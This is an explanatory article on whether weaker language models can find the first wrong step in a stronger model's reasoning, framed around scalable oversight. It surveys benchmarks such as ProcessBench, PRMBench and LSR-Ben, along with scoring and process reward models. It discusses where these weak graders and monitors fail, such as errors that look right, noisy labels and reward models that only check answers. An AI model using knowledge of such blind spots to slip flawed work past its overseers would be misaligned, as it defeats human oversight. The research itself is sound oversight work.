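# Can weaker models locate the first wrong step in a stronger model's reasoning?

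## The task and how it is scored

In first-error location, one language model reads another model's step-by-step solution to a problem and names the first wrong step. Language models do better on many reasoning problems when they write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which is called chain of thought, and a second model can inspect those steps. The solver (also called the generator or prover) writes the solution, and the grader (also called the verifier, critic or judge) inspects it. A step is one numbered unit of the written solution, usually a paragraph.

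The grader may be weaker than the solver. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure a model's ability by its solve rate, which is the share of 64 sampled attempts at each problem that end in the correct answer, averaged over all the problems. They measure graders the same way, by prompting them to solve the problems themselves. The capability gap is the solver's solve rate minus the grader's on the same problems. If the solver solves 80% of a set and the grader 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

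Such gaps are the concern of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for the overseer to judge unaided. A human or machine overseer in that position cannot grade a solution by solving the problem independently, but might still find the first wrong step in a stronger system's reasoning. First-error location is a way to measure how often the overseer can do this.

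### Why ask for a step number

A step number is more useful to an overseer than a verdict of correct or incorrect because it leaves less to check. An overseer told that step 6 of a ten-step solution is wrong can start with that step instead of searching all ten. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, make the same point about software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. They also treat noticing that an answer has a flaw and pointing out the flaw as separate abilities, since a model may be able to do one without the other. An overseer can check a reported error at step 6 more or less in isolation, but if the grader reports that every step is sound, the overseer must either trust the report or read the whole solution.

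Even where an answer key exists, checking the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the steps, because wrong reasoning can end in a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model is asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues counted these hidden flaws separately from wrong answers for safety reasons, because a simple filter that removes solutions with wrong answers does not catch them.

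On harder problems, solutions that reach the right answer often contain a flawed step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *PROCESSBENCH* that human experts found a flawed step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection.

### The definition and an example

ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, defines the task formally. The grader receives a problem P and a solution S = {s_0, s_1, …, s_(n−1)} and must output one index i from {−1, 0, …, n−1}. An output of −1 means all steps are correct, and any other value means the earliest error occurs at step s_i. Counting starts at zero, so "step 2" is the third paragraph of the solution.

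The benchmark uses a broad definition of error that includes wrong calculations, misused formulas, invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions, misunderstandings of a concept or of the problem, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. Zheng and colleagues gave these as typical cases and told their annotators to rely on their own expertise for others.

Item math-22 shows the task at its simplest. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solver, a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, proceeded as follows.

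- Step 0 recalls that the cosine function repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 asserts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) for any angle, and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3 uses the fact that cosine is an even function, so that cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This reasoning leads to n = 28, which is wrong. Steps 0 and 1 are sound. The identity in step 2 is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The cosine of 208° is about −0.88, while the cosine of 28° is about +0.88. The solver needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152°, the correct answer. The grader should therefore output 2.

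QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, returned 2 when Zheng and colleagues gave it this item. It went through the paragraphs in order, did not immediately accept or reject the identity, and then tested it with θ = 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2 and the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, so the identity fails. This check did not require the answer to the original problem. One counterexample was enough because the solver had stated its false claim explicitly and in general form. When the error is an omitted case or an unstated assumption, the grader has no such statement to test.

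### Why only the first error counts

Step 3 of the cosine example is true but useless, because it transforms a quantity that should never have appeared. One annotator could reasonably mark it correct and another incorrect. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a solver that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The later algebra may follow every rule and still operate on the wrong number. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of harder mathematics, resolves the ambiguity with a prompt that counts a step as incorrect if it rests on an earlier error. The first error is in the same place whether or not later steps that depend on it are counted as incorrect, so it is a more consistent target than a label for every step.

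The convention began as a way to collect training data. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, asked annotators to mark the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They labelled every step before it correct, and that step and every later one incorrect. Each mark therefore labelled a whole solution, and 1,560 annotated solutions gave 9,856 step labels. They used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step for correctness.

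Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, carried the practice to a much larger scale at OpenAI, with about 800,000 step labels. For most of that collection, labellers stopped at a solution's first bad step. The researchers chose this rule partly to allow a fair comparison with training on final results alone, since the two kinds of feedback then differ only in whether they locate the first mistake in a flawed solution. The rule also kept the labelling effort similar for both. Without an easily checked final answer, they noted, judging whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake.

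Even with this convention, standards can disagree about which step is the first error. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a grader trained on labels derived with Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Those labels mark the first step that lacks justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A true but unproved statement can therefore be an error under the Lean labels but acceptable under ProcessBench, so the Lean labels may place the first error earlier. In one training run, the number of flags that the grader placed before ProcessBench's reference step rose from 158 to 379. The developers suspect that the difference in labelling caused the rise but have not tested this.

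A second difficulty is that the first visible inconsistency in a solution may appear later than the error that caused it, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. A solver that misreads a condition early on may write several plausible steps before two lines contradict each other, and a grader that marks the contradiction has missed the first wrong step.

### Detection, location and F1

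Detection means correctly judging whether a solution contains any error, and location means identifying the step where the first error occurs. A grader that rejects a flawed solution but picks the wrong step has detected the error without locating it.

Two rates measure detection. The catch rate is the share of flawed solutions that the grader rejects, and the pass rate is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Zhou and colleagues, like many others, call these the true negative rate (TNR) and the true positive rate (TPR). Neither means much alone, since a grader that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Both rates also depend on how a study defines a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues go by the final answer, so rejecting the face-mask solution for its reasoning would lower a grader's pass rate, while the same rejection would count as right in ProcessBench.

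ProcessBench combines location with the pass rate in a single score, the location F1. Let L be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step, and let P be the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × L × P / (L + P)

Suppose a grader reads 100 flawed and 100 flawless solutions. It rejects 60 of the flawed ones, names the right step in 30 of those 60, and passes 90 of the flawless ones. Its catch rate is 60%, but L is 30% and P is 90%, so F1 = 2 × 0.30 × 0.90 / 1.20 = 45%. An ordinary average of L and P would be 60%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, which keeps trivial strategies from scoring well. For example, a grader that always answers "no error" passes every flawless solution but locates no errors, so its F1 is 0, although its ordinary average would be 50%.

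Real models come close to both extremes. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 98.3% of flawless solutions but located only 0.9% of first errors, for an F1 of 1.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.0% of first errors but passed only 0.8% of flawless solutions, for an F1 of 1.6%. The F1 scores are nearly equal even though the first model accepts almost every solution and the second finds fault with almost every one, so it helps to see L and P alongside any F1.

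The score also doesn't reflect whether a wrong answer is too early or too late, or by how many steps. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) calls naming a step after the first error a soundness mistake and naming a step before it a completeness mistake. The difference would matter to an overseer, because an early flag sends them to a correct step, while a late flag leaves the real error among the steps the grader has cleared.

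Finally, a grader can locate some first errors by luck, because solutions are short and errors cluster in certain positions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing by position alone finds between 19% and 23% of first errors in the flawed solutions from three parts of ProcessBench. Two fairly small graders, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, found about half on grade-school problems and about a third on Omni-MATH, so their lead over guessing shrank from around 30 points to around 10. The 30% in the worked example above would be only modestly better than guessing.

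### Two opposed expectations

A weaker model might be able to grade a stronger model's reasoning because checking is often easier than solving. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check, as the AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Computer scientists have a related formal conjecture, P ≠ NP, which implies that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to verify but hard to find. Language model researchers call the idea the generation-verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes a form of it that is directly relevant to weak graders, in which models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own even though they can't match them.

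Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, based part of his case for AI-assisted oversight on this principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his examples is peer review at a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers spend perhaps 12 hours in total on a paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write, yet separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

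The principle's own supporters list several exceptions. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. Leike adds that inputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and that rewriting a program from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that anyone who can solve a problem with one correct answer can also check a proposed answer, by solving the problem and comparing. It adds that when many answers are acceptable, producing one can be easier than judging an arbitrary candidate.

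Checking a written solution is probably harder than the sudoku comparison suggests. The final number may be unique, but many routes lead to it, so a grader given the number still has to judge the route taken. ProcessBench's doctoral-level annotators only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves, and Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them reference solutions.

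A stronger solver's errors may instead be harder to see, because it makes fewer obvious mistakes and those that remain are more likely to look right. Saunders and colleagues saw signs of this in text summaries. Human labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and in more than 30% of those from the best. Part of that difference is because the better models wrote better summaries. But even among the summaries in which labellers did find a flaw, those from larger models were harder for the critic models to criticise helpfully.

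Saunders and colleagues describe "two competing trends", in which larger models make subtler mistakes but also become better critics. In their experiments the second trend was stronger, and larger models criticised their own summaries more helpfully than smaller models criticised theirs. But the same model was both solver and grader, so the two abilities grew together. When a weaker model grades a stronger one, the mistakes become subtler as the solver improves, while the grader's ability stays the same. The grader may still find checking easier than solving, but it is unclear how wide the capability gap can grow before the subtler mistakes cancel that advantage.

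## How the tests are built and who made the errors in them

To find out how large a capability gap a grader can cope with, researchers need flawed solutions whose first wrong step they already know. They can collect natural errors, which a model made while trying to solve a problem, and pay people to find them. Or they can have a model insert an error into a correct solution. ProcessBench uses natural errors, and its scores are hard to interpret without knowing how its developers chose and labelled them.

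### Building ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, took their problems from four public collections. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers dropped the less accurate models from the two Olympiad-level parts, leaving eight.

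Some solvers wrote many short paragraphs, and others packed several deductions into one block. This affects the test because an error is easier to locate in one long block than in one of five short fragments. To make the steps more even, the researchers removed every line break and asked one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to put paragraph breaks back in without changing the wording. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed.

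They then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each from GSM8K and 500 of each from the other three collections, for a total of 3,400. The doctoral-level annotators had passed an entrance test and could see the reference solutions as they worked. Three of them labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three people had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They also discarded the few solutions, under 1%, that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find. Altogether, they discarded about 30% of the material during annotation.

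| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed / flawless solutions | 207 / 193 | 594 / 406 | 661 / 339 | 759 / 241 |
| Right-answer solutions with a flawed step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| First three experts agreed (flawed solutions) | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed (flawless solutions) | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| First errors that o1-mini located | 88.9% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 74.8% |
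| Flawless solutions that o1-mini passed | 97.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 91.7% |

The solutions were split evenly between right and wrong final answers, but many right answers on hard problems rest on a flawed step. After labelling, Omni-MATH had three flawed solutions for every flawless one. About a third of the flawed solutions, 259 of 759, reach the right answer.

The experts agreed much less often about flawed solutions than about flawless ones. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts chose the same step in fewer than half of the flawed solutions. Even that figure overstates agreement, because it excludes the discarded solutions, on which no three of five experts agreed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include especially hard problems. The benchmark therefore underrepresents the errors that are hardest to locate, which would presumably give a weak overseer the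 most trouble.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In the original tests, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, averaged a location F1 of 61.9 over the four parts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 87.9. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 71.5, but that score came from a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o and o1-mini had one attempt each. When QwQ had a single attempt and always chose the most probable next word, it averaged about 49. So a 20-point gap between two graders in different papers may reflect the testing procedure as much as the models.

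Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested newer models on ProcessBench with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1, all below the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. Graders trained specifically to judge steps scored lower still. In a comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, the best new grader of this kind reached 75.8, and o1-mini's score was the highest ProcessBench score listed.

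Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, did about as well as o1-mini on GSM8K and MATH, the two easier parts of ProcessBench. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, wanted to use Opus 5.5 as an automatic judge to find the first errors of four small open models, and first checked it on 200 ProcessBench items, half from each part. It named the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 flawless ones, which gives an F1 of about 91. o1-mini had scored 93.2 on GSM8K and 88.9 on MATH. With only 100 flawed solutions, the true rate at which Opus 5.5 finds the exact step could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%, so these results don't show which model is better.

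Theron also gave Opus 5.5 a reference solution and the correct answer, as the human annotators had, whereas o1-mini saw only the problem and the solution it was checking. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correct answer alone helps by having eight models grade 237 solutions to hard physics questions with and without it. With the answer, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the pass rate) rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. The share of errors they located exactly rose less, from 26.1% to 37.9%.

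Most of the gain in detection came from comparing final answers. Knowing the correct answer raised the catch rate by 30 points when the solver's answer was wrong, but did not raise it, and may have lowered it, when the answer was right and a step was flawed. A full reference solution of the kind Theron supplied probably helps more in locating the error than the answer alone, because the grader can look for where the two derivations diverge. An overseer of a stronger system would usually have neither a reference solution nor the correct answer.

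### How far wrong labels limit the scores

Errors in the labels may partly explain why o1-mini in 2024 and much stronger models in 2026 all score between 80 and 90. A grader that finds a real error the experts missed is marked wrong. Zheng and colleagues say that some labels may be wrong, especially on the Olympiad-level problems, but don't estimate how many.

By a rough estimate from the experts' agreement figures, o1-mini was already close to matching the final labels as often as a single expert with a reference solution. Each solution kept in the tests has three to five expert labels, exactly three of which match the final label. The flawed Omni-MATH solutions average 3.8 labels each, so about 79% of the individual experts' labels matched the final one. The same calculation gives 81% for OlympiadBench, 84% for MATH and 87% for GSM8K. On the same solutions, o1-mini matched the final label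 75%, 80%, 84% and 89% of the time, respectively.

A grader could still score above 79%, because an expert who dissented may have made a mistake, and a better grader could agree with the majority more often than the average expert did. The estimate is also biased in the experts' favour, because their own votes helped decide the final labels and the most disputed solutions were removed. But given how often the experts disagreed, a gap of a few points between two graders in the high 80s is weak evidence of which one finds errors better. A new panel could provide better evidence by examining the items where strong graders disagree with the labels.

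Labels are less reliable when the solvers are stronger. Yeadon and colleagues studied the labelling of solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection meant to be hard for current systems. In a pilot, six annotators each labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an idea and then drops it. In the main study, two debating models labelled the solutions separately from the physicists. When both the models and the physicists identified a wrong step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% if steps were picked at random.

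Noisy labels still explain only part of the graders' failures in that study. Without the answer, the graders located 26% of errors over all flawed solutions and 38% on the 19 where the physicists, the debating models and the final adjudication all chose the same step. Those 19 may also be easier than the rest, which would make the effect of clean labels look larger than it is.

Counting near misses as hits would raise Opus 5.5's score from 85 to 94 of the 100 flawed ProcessBench items, but it would also make random guesses more likely to count as correct. Flawed solutions in GSM8K and MATH average only five to seven steps, so a three-step window covers a large part of a solution. When Yeadon and colleagues allowed a difference of one step, the score expected from random placement rose more than the graders' actual score did.

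### Natural and inserted errors

One way to get cleaner labels is to choose problems that leave no room for reasonable disagreement. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) does this with BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to problems from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, simple logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and closing nested brackets in the right order. The researchers picked tasks that needed no expertise to check and that PaLM 2 did badly on, so that its solutions would contain plenty of natural errors.

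In one example, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step put three of the words in order but left out "hypochlorite", and its fifth step gave all four in the correct order. The answer is right, but the first error is at step 4, and a reader needs no special knowledge to see it. At least three annotators marked each solution in four of the tasks, and a program marked the bracket task. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

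The models of 2023 still did poorly. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when it judged each step separately and 39.8% when it read the whole solution and named a step. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata reran the test with models trained to reason at length (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). OpenAI's o3 scored between 82.7% and 92.0% on four of the tasks, where GPT-4 had scored between 17.1% and 62.3%.

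Word sorting remained difficult, with o3 getting only 64.3%. The annotators were almost unanimous, so disagreement among them cannot be the cause. But they worked from written guidelines about what counts as a mistake, and a grader without those guidelines could choose a different label, so their high agreement does not rule out a mismatch of standards.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MR-Ben*, collected natural errors from a wider range of subjects, with 5,975 questions in fields including logic, chemistry and programming. The grader must locate the error, explain it and correct it. The survey *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an example from the test in which the solution inverts a ratio in Graham's law, which relates how fast a gas leaks through a small hole to the mass of its molecules. Asking for an explanation guards against lucky guesses,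 because a grader that picks the right step by chance will usually give the wrong reason. Zeng and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 models did well on the test in 2024, while many other leading models did much worse.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from the dataset that Lightman and colleagues had released, so that each contained an error of a given class. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine classes. Eight classes contain faults such as circular logic, a contradiction between steps, a missing condition, or a rule applied outside the domain where it holds. The ninth contains only correct alternative solutions, to see whether a grader rejects unfamiliar methods.

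Inserted errors are easy to produce, and they come already labeled because GPT-4o was told which kind of error to insert. They also let researchers compare graders on one kind of error at a time. The labels are not perfect, though. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted just over 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. PRMBench also counts a redundant step as an error, while ProcessBench's definition does not. Human graders scored 83.8 on PRMBench's combined measure, and the best of the 25 models in the original tests scored 68.8. Zhang and colleagues have since reached 74.6 with a trained grader.

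The weakness of the method is that a deliberately inserted error may not look like one a solver would make. When a solver miscalculates, it usually carries the wrong value forward, so the later steps are consistent with the mistake. In PRMBench, the first error falls on average at about step 8 of 13, yet only about two steps in a solution count as wrong. Many of the later steps therefore seem to continue as if the error had never happened. This inconsistency is a clue that a natural error often would not provide.

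Rankings on PRMBench and ProcessBench suggest that the two benchmarks measure different abilities. On PRMBench, Skywork-PRM-7B, a trained step grader, scored 65.1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 63.6. On ProcessBench the order reverses, with Skywork at 42.1 and QwQ at 71.5. The benchmarks use different problems, and their absolute scores are not comparable because the scoring formulas differ. But a researcher who picked a grader by its PRMBench score could end up with one that misses most natural errors on hard problems. Tests with natural errors are a better guide for choosing a grader to oversee a stronger solver.

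### Science and logic problems

LSR-Ben applies ProcessBench's method outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues collected 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees labelled each solution, and for science problems their degrees were in the relevant subject. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise their labels over two rounds. The researchers excluded about 15% of the material, and all three annotators ended up agreeing on 76% of the solutions that remained. Because the annotators could persuade each other, this agreement rate is not comparable with ProcessBench's, where extra experts broke the ties.

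Every grader did much worse than on ProcessBench. The figures below are location F1 scores. All the models except the trained step grader had extended reasoning on.

| Grader | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben (average of nine fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (trained step grader) | 78.3 | 37.4 |

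Sun and colleagues conclude that graders are markedly weaker outside mathematics, but LSR-Ben differs from ProcessBench in more than subject. Its solutions average 13.7 steps against 7.1, which gives graders more chances to pick the wrong step, and some of its solvers are much stronger. Scores also vary a good deal between subjects. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 75.6 on inductive problems, which ask for a rule that fits given examples, and 50.1 on deductive ones.

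The small graders' scores dropped the most from ProcessBench to LSR-Ben. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored within 11 points of Gemini 3.8 Flash on ProcessBench but 32 points below it on LSR-Ben. A ProcessBench score in the 70s is therefore weak evidence that a small grader will score as well on longer solutions from better solvers.

With extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled error in 42% of flawed solutions and missed the labelled error in 18%. The trained grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged an earlier step in 17% and missed the error in 57%. Some of GPT-5.5's early flags may be correct if it applies a stricter standard than the annotators did or notices problems they missed. This could also partly explain why it trails o1-mini on ProcessBench, although the published scores are not enough to tell.

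### Stronger graders, weaker solvers

The best scores on these tests come from graders that are far stronger than the solvers they check. The ProcessBench solvers all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 72 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 can very probably solve the grade-school and competition problems itself and look for where a solver went wrong. In the terms of the previous section, the capability gap is negative. An overseer of a superhuman system would be weaker than the system it checks, so we can't infer from Opus 5.5's score of 85 out of 100 how well that overseer would do.

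ProcessBench includes some cases in which a weaker model grades a stronger model's solution. Solvers with 70 or 72 billion parameters wrote 354 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, and the graders included several models with 7 or 8 billion. But Zheng and colleagues combine all solvers in each grader's score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct located 26.2% of first errors on Omni-MATH, for example, but those include errors by models its own size as well as by models ten times larger. LSR-Ben's main results have the same limitation. Selecting solutions by final answer also gives a strong solver's rare failures far more weight in the test than they would have in use.

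The results differ when frontier models wrote all the solutions, as in Hard2Verify's proofs and the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues. Qwen3-32B scored 76.5 on ProcessBench with extended reasoning and 65.9 without it. On the physics solutions, with no reference answer, it caught 68% of the flawed ones but passed only 38% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. Anthropic's Fable 5, the strongest of the eight graders, reached 84%. The physics questions are also much harder than most of ProcessBench, so the solvers' strength cannot explain the whole drop. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that keeps the problems fixed and changes only the solver.

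## How a grader arrives at a step number

The graders in these tests choose a step number in one of two ways. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and a fixed rule picks the first step whose score is too low. A critic writes out its reasoning about the solution and then names a step. Any general language model can act as a critic when prompted, and researchers have also trained small models for this task. Some of these small critics outscore general models ten times their size on ProcessBench. How far this supports using weak models to oversee stronger ones depends on the source of the critics' training data and on which models wrote the solutions they graded.

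### From scores to a step number

A PRM begins as an ordinary language model. In a common design, its developers swap the layer that predicts the next word for a small one that outputs a single number, and they read that number at the end of each step. The score depends on the problem and on the solution up to that point, but not on anything later. Let r_t be the score for step t, between 0 and 1, and let y_t be its training label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training minimises

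loss = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

so a confident score that contradicts the label carries a heavy penalty.

The user sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the error. With a threshold of 0.5 and scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.22 and 0.64, the answer is step 2, counting from zero. If every score is above the threshold, the answer is −1.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains why this rule should work. Each label describes the whole solution up to and including a step, not just that step. Once an error has occurred, every longer stretch of the solution contains it too, so the first stretch the PRM flags should end at the first wrong step.

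The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Zheng and colleagues tested two PRMs from Skywork that output scores without a cutoff, and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K, the grade-school part of ProcessBench. At that threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of flawless GSM8K solutions but only 31.9% of flawless OlympiadBench ones. Either the threshold was too strict for hard problems or the scores were no longer very informative on them. An overseer with no labelled examples at the solver's level would face the same difficulty, because it would have to set its threshold using easier work.

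### Labels from people and labels from sampling

Human step labels make good training data, but they are expensive. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K, the public version of the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected at OpenAI. The PRM averaged a location F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. Their method needs problems with known answers and a second model, the completer. To label step t, the completer receives the solution up to and including that step and writes N different continuations through to a final answer. The label comes from counting how many of them are right:

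soft label = (continuations that reach the known answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, otherwise 0

With N = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer, they labelled about 440,000 solutions without any human step labels.

Suppose a solution has four steps, numbered 0 to 3, and of eight continuations from each step, 7, 6, 2 and 0 reach the right answer. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, which gives 0.875, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so a cutoff of 0.5 puts the first error at step 2. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, which gives 1, 1, 1 and 0 and puts the first error at step 3. If the solver made a sign error in step 2 and two continuations happened to undo it, the hard labels place the error one step late.

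Hard problems cause the opposite mistake. If the completer reaches the right answer only 5% of the time even from a correct first step, all eight continuations will fail with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%, and the hard label will then mark that step as wrong.

Shao and colleagues checked their method on 160 GSM8K steps they had labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More continuations made them less accurate, apparently because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. The labels also got markedly worse when the researchers removed the test questions from the completer's training data. Label quality therefore depends on how well the completer can solve the problem, which seriously limits the method for grading solutions to problems that only a stronger model can solve.

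### Recoverable steps and correct steps

A sampled label estimates whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the step is correct. In the face-mask solution described earlier, the solver wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". A continuation from there could easily reach the correct answer, 12, so sampling would probably label the step as correct.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of training labels matters. Working on Alibaba's Qwen models, they trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench.

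| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Sampling gave the best result on grade-school problems and the worst on Olympiad-level ones. The human labels gave the best overall result with less than a third of the data, although they covered only competition problems from MATH.

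Solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step test the difference most directly. On the 259 such solutions in the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located 1.2% of the errors, while the PRM trained on human labels located 28.2%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also had several public PRMs grade sampled solutions. Four of them, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs had largely come to check the answer.

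To remedy this, the researchers combined two imperfect sources of labels. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, judge the steps of each solution, and kept the solution only if the model and the sampled labels agreed on where the first error was. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the model's labels for all 860,000, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels.

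The researchers also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Raising that number made the PRM worse, so they labeled a step wrong in the training data only if all eight failed. This cutoff is separate from the threshold on the finished PRM's scores.

The resulting graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. In the 259 solutions with right answers, they located 56.0% and 64.5% of the errors, respectively. Filtering helped, but it required known answers and a judge with 72 billion parameters.

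### Errors that the solver later repairs

Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back, and a PRM that treats everything after the first error as wrong cannot represent this. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, estimate two probabilities at each step. The break probability, α, is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was sound. The repair probability, β, is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. If p_t is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

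p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × β_t

Suppose that p is 0.9 and the next step has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. The probability falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the solver corrects itself in the following step, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.7, the probability rises to about 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 still identifies the step where the error entered, and the later score shows that the solver probably fixed it.

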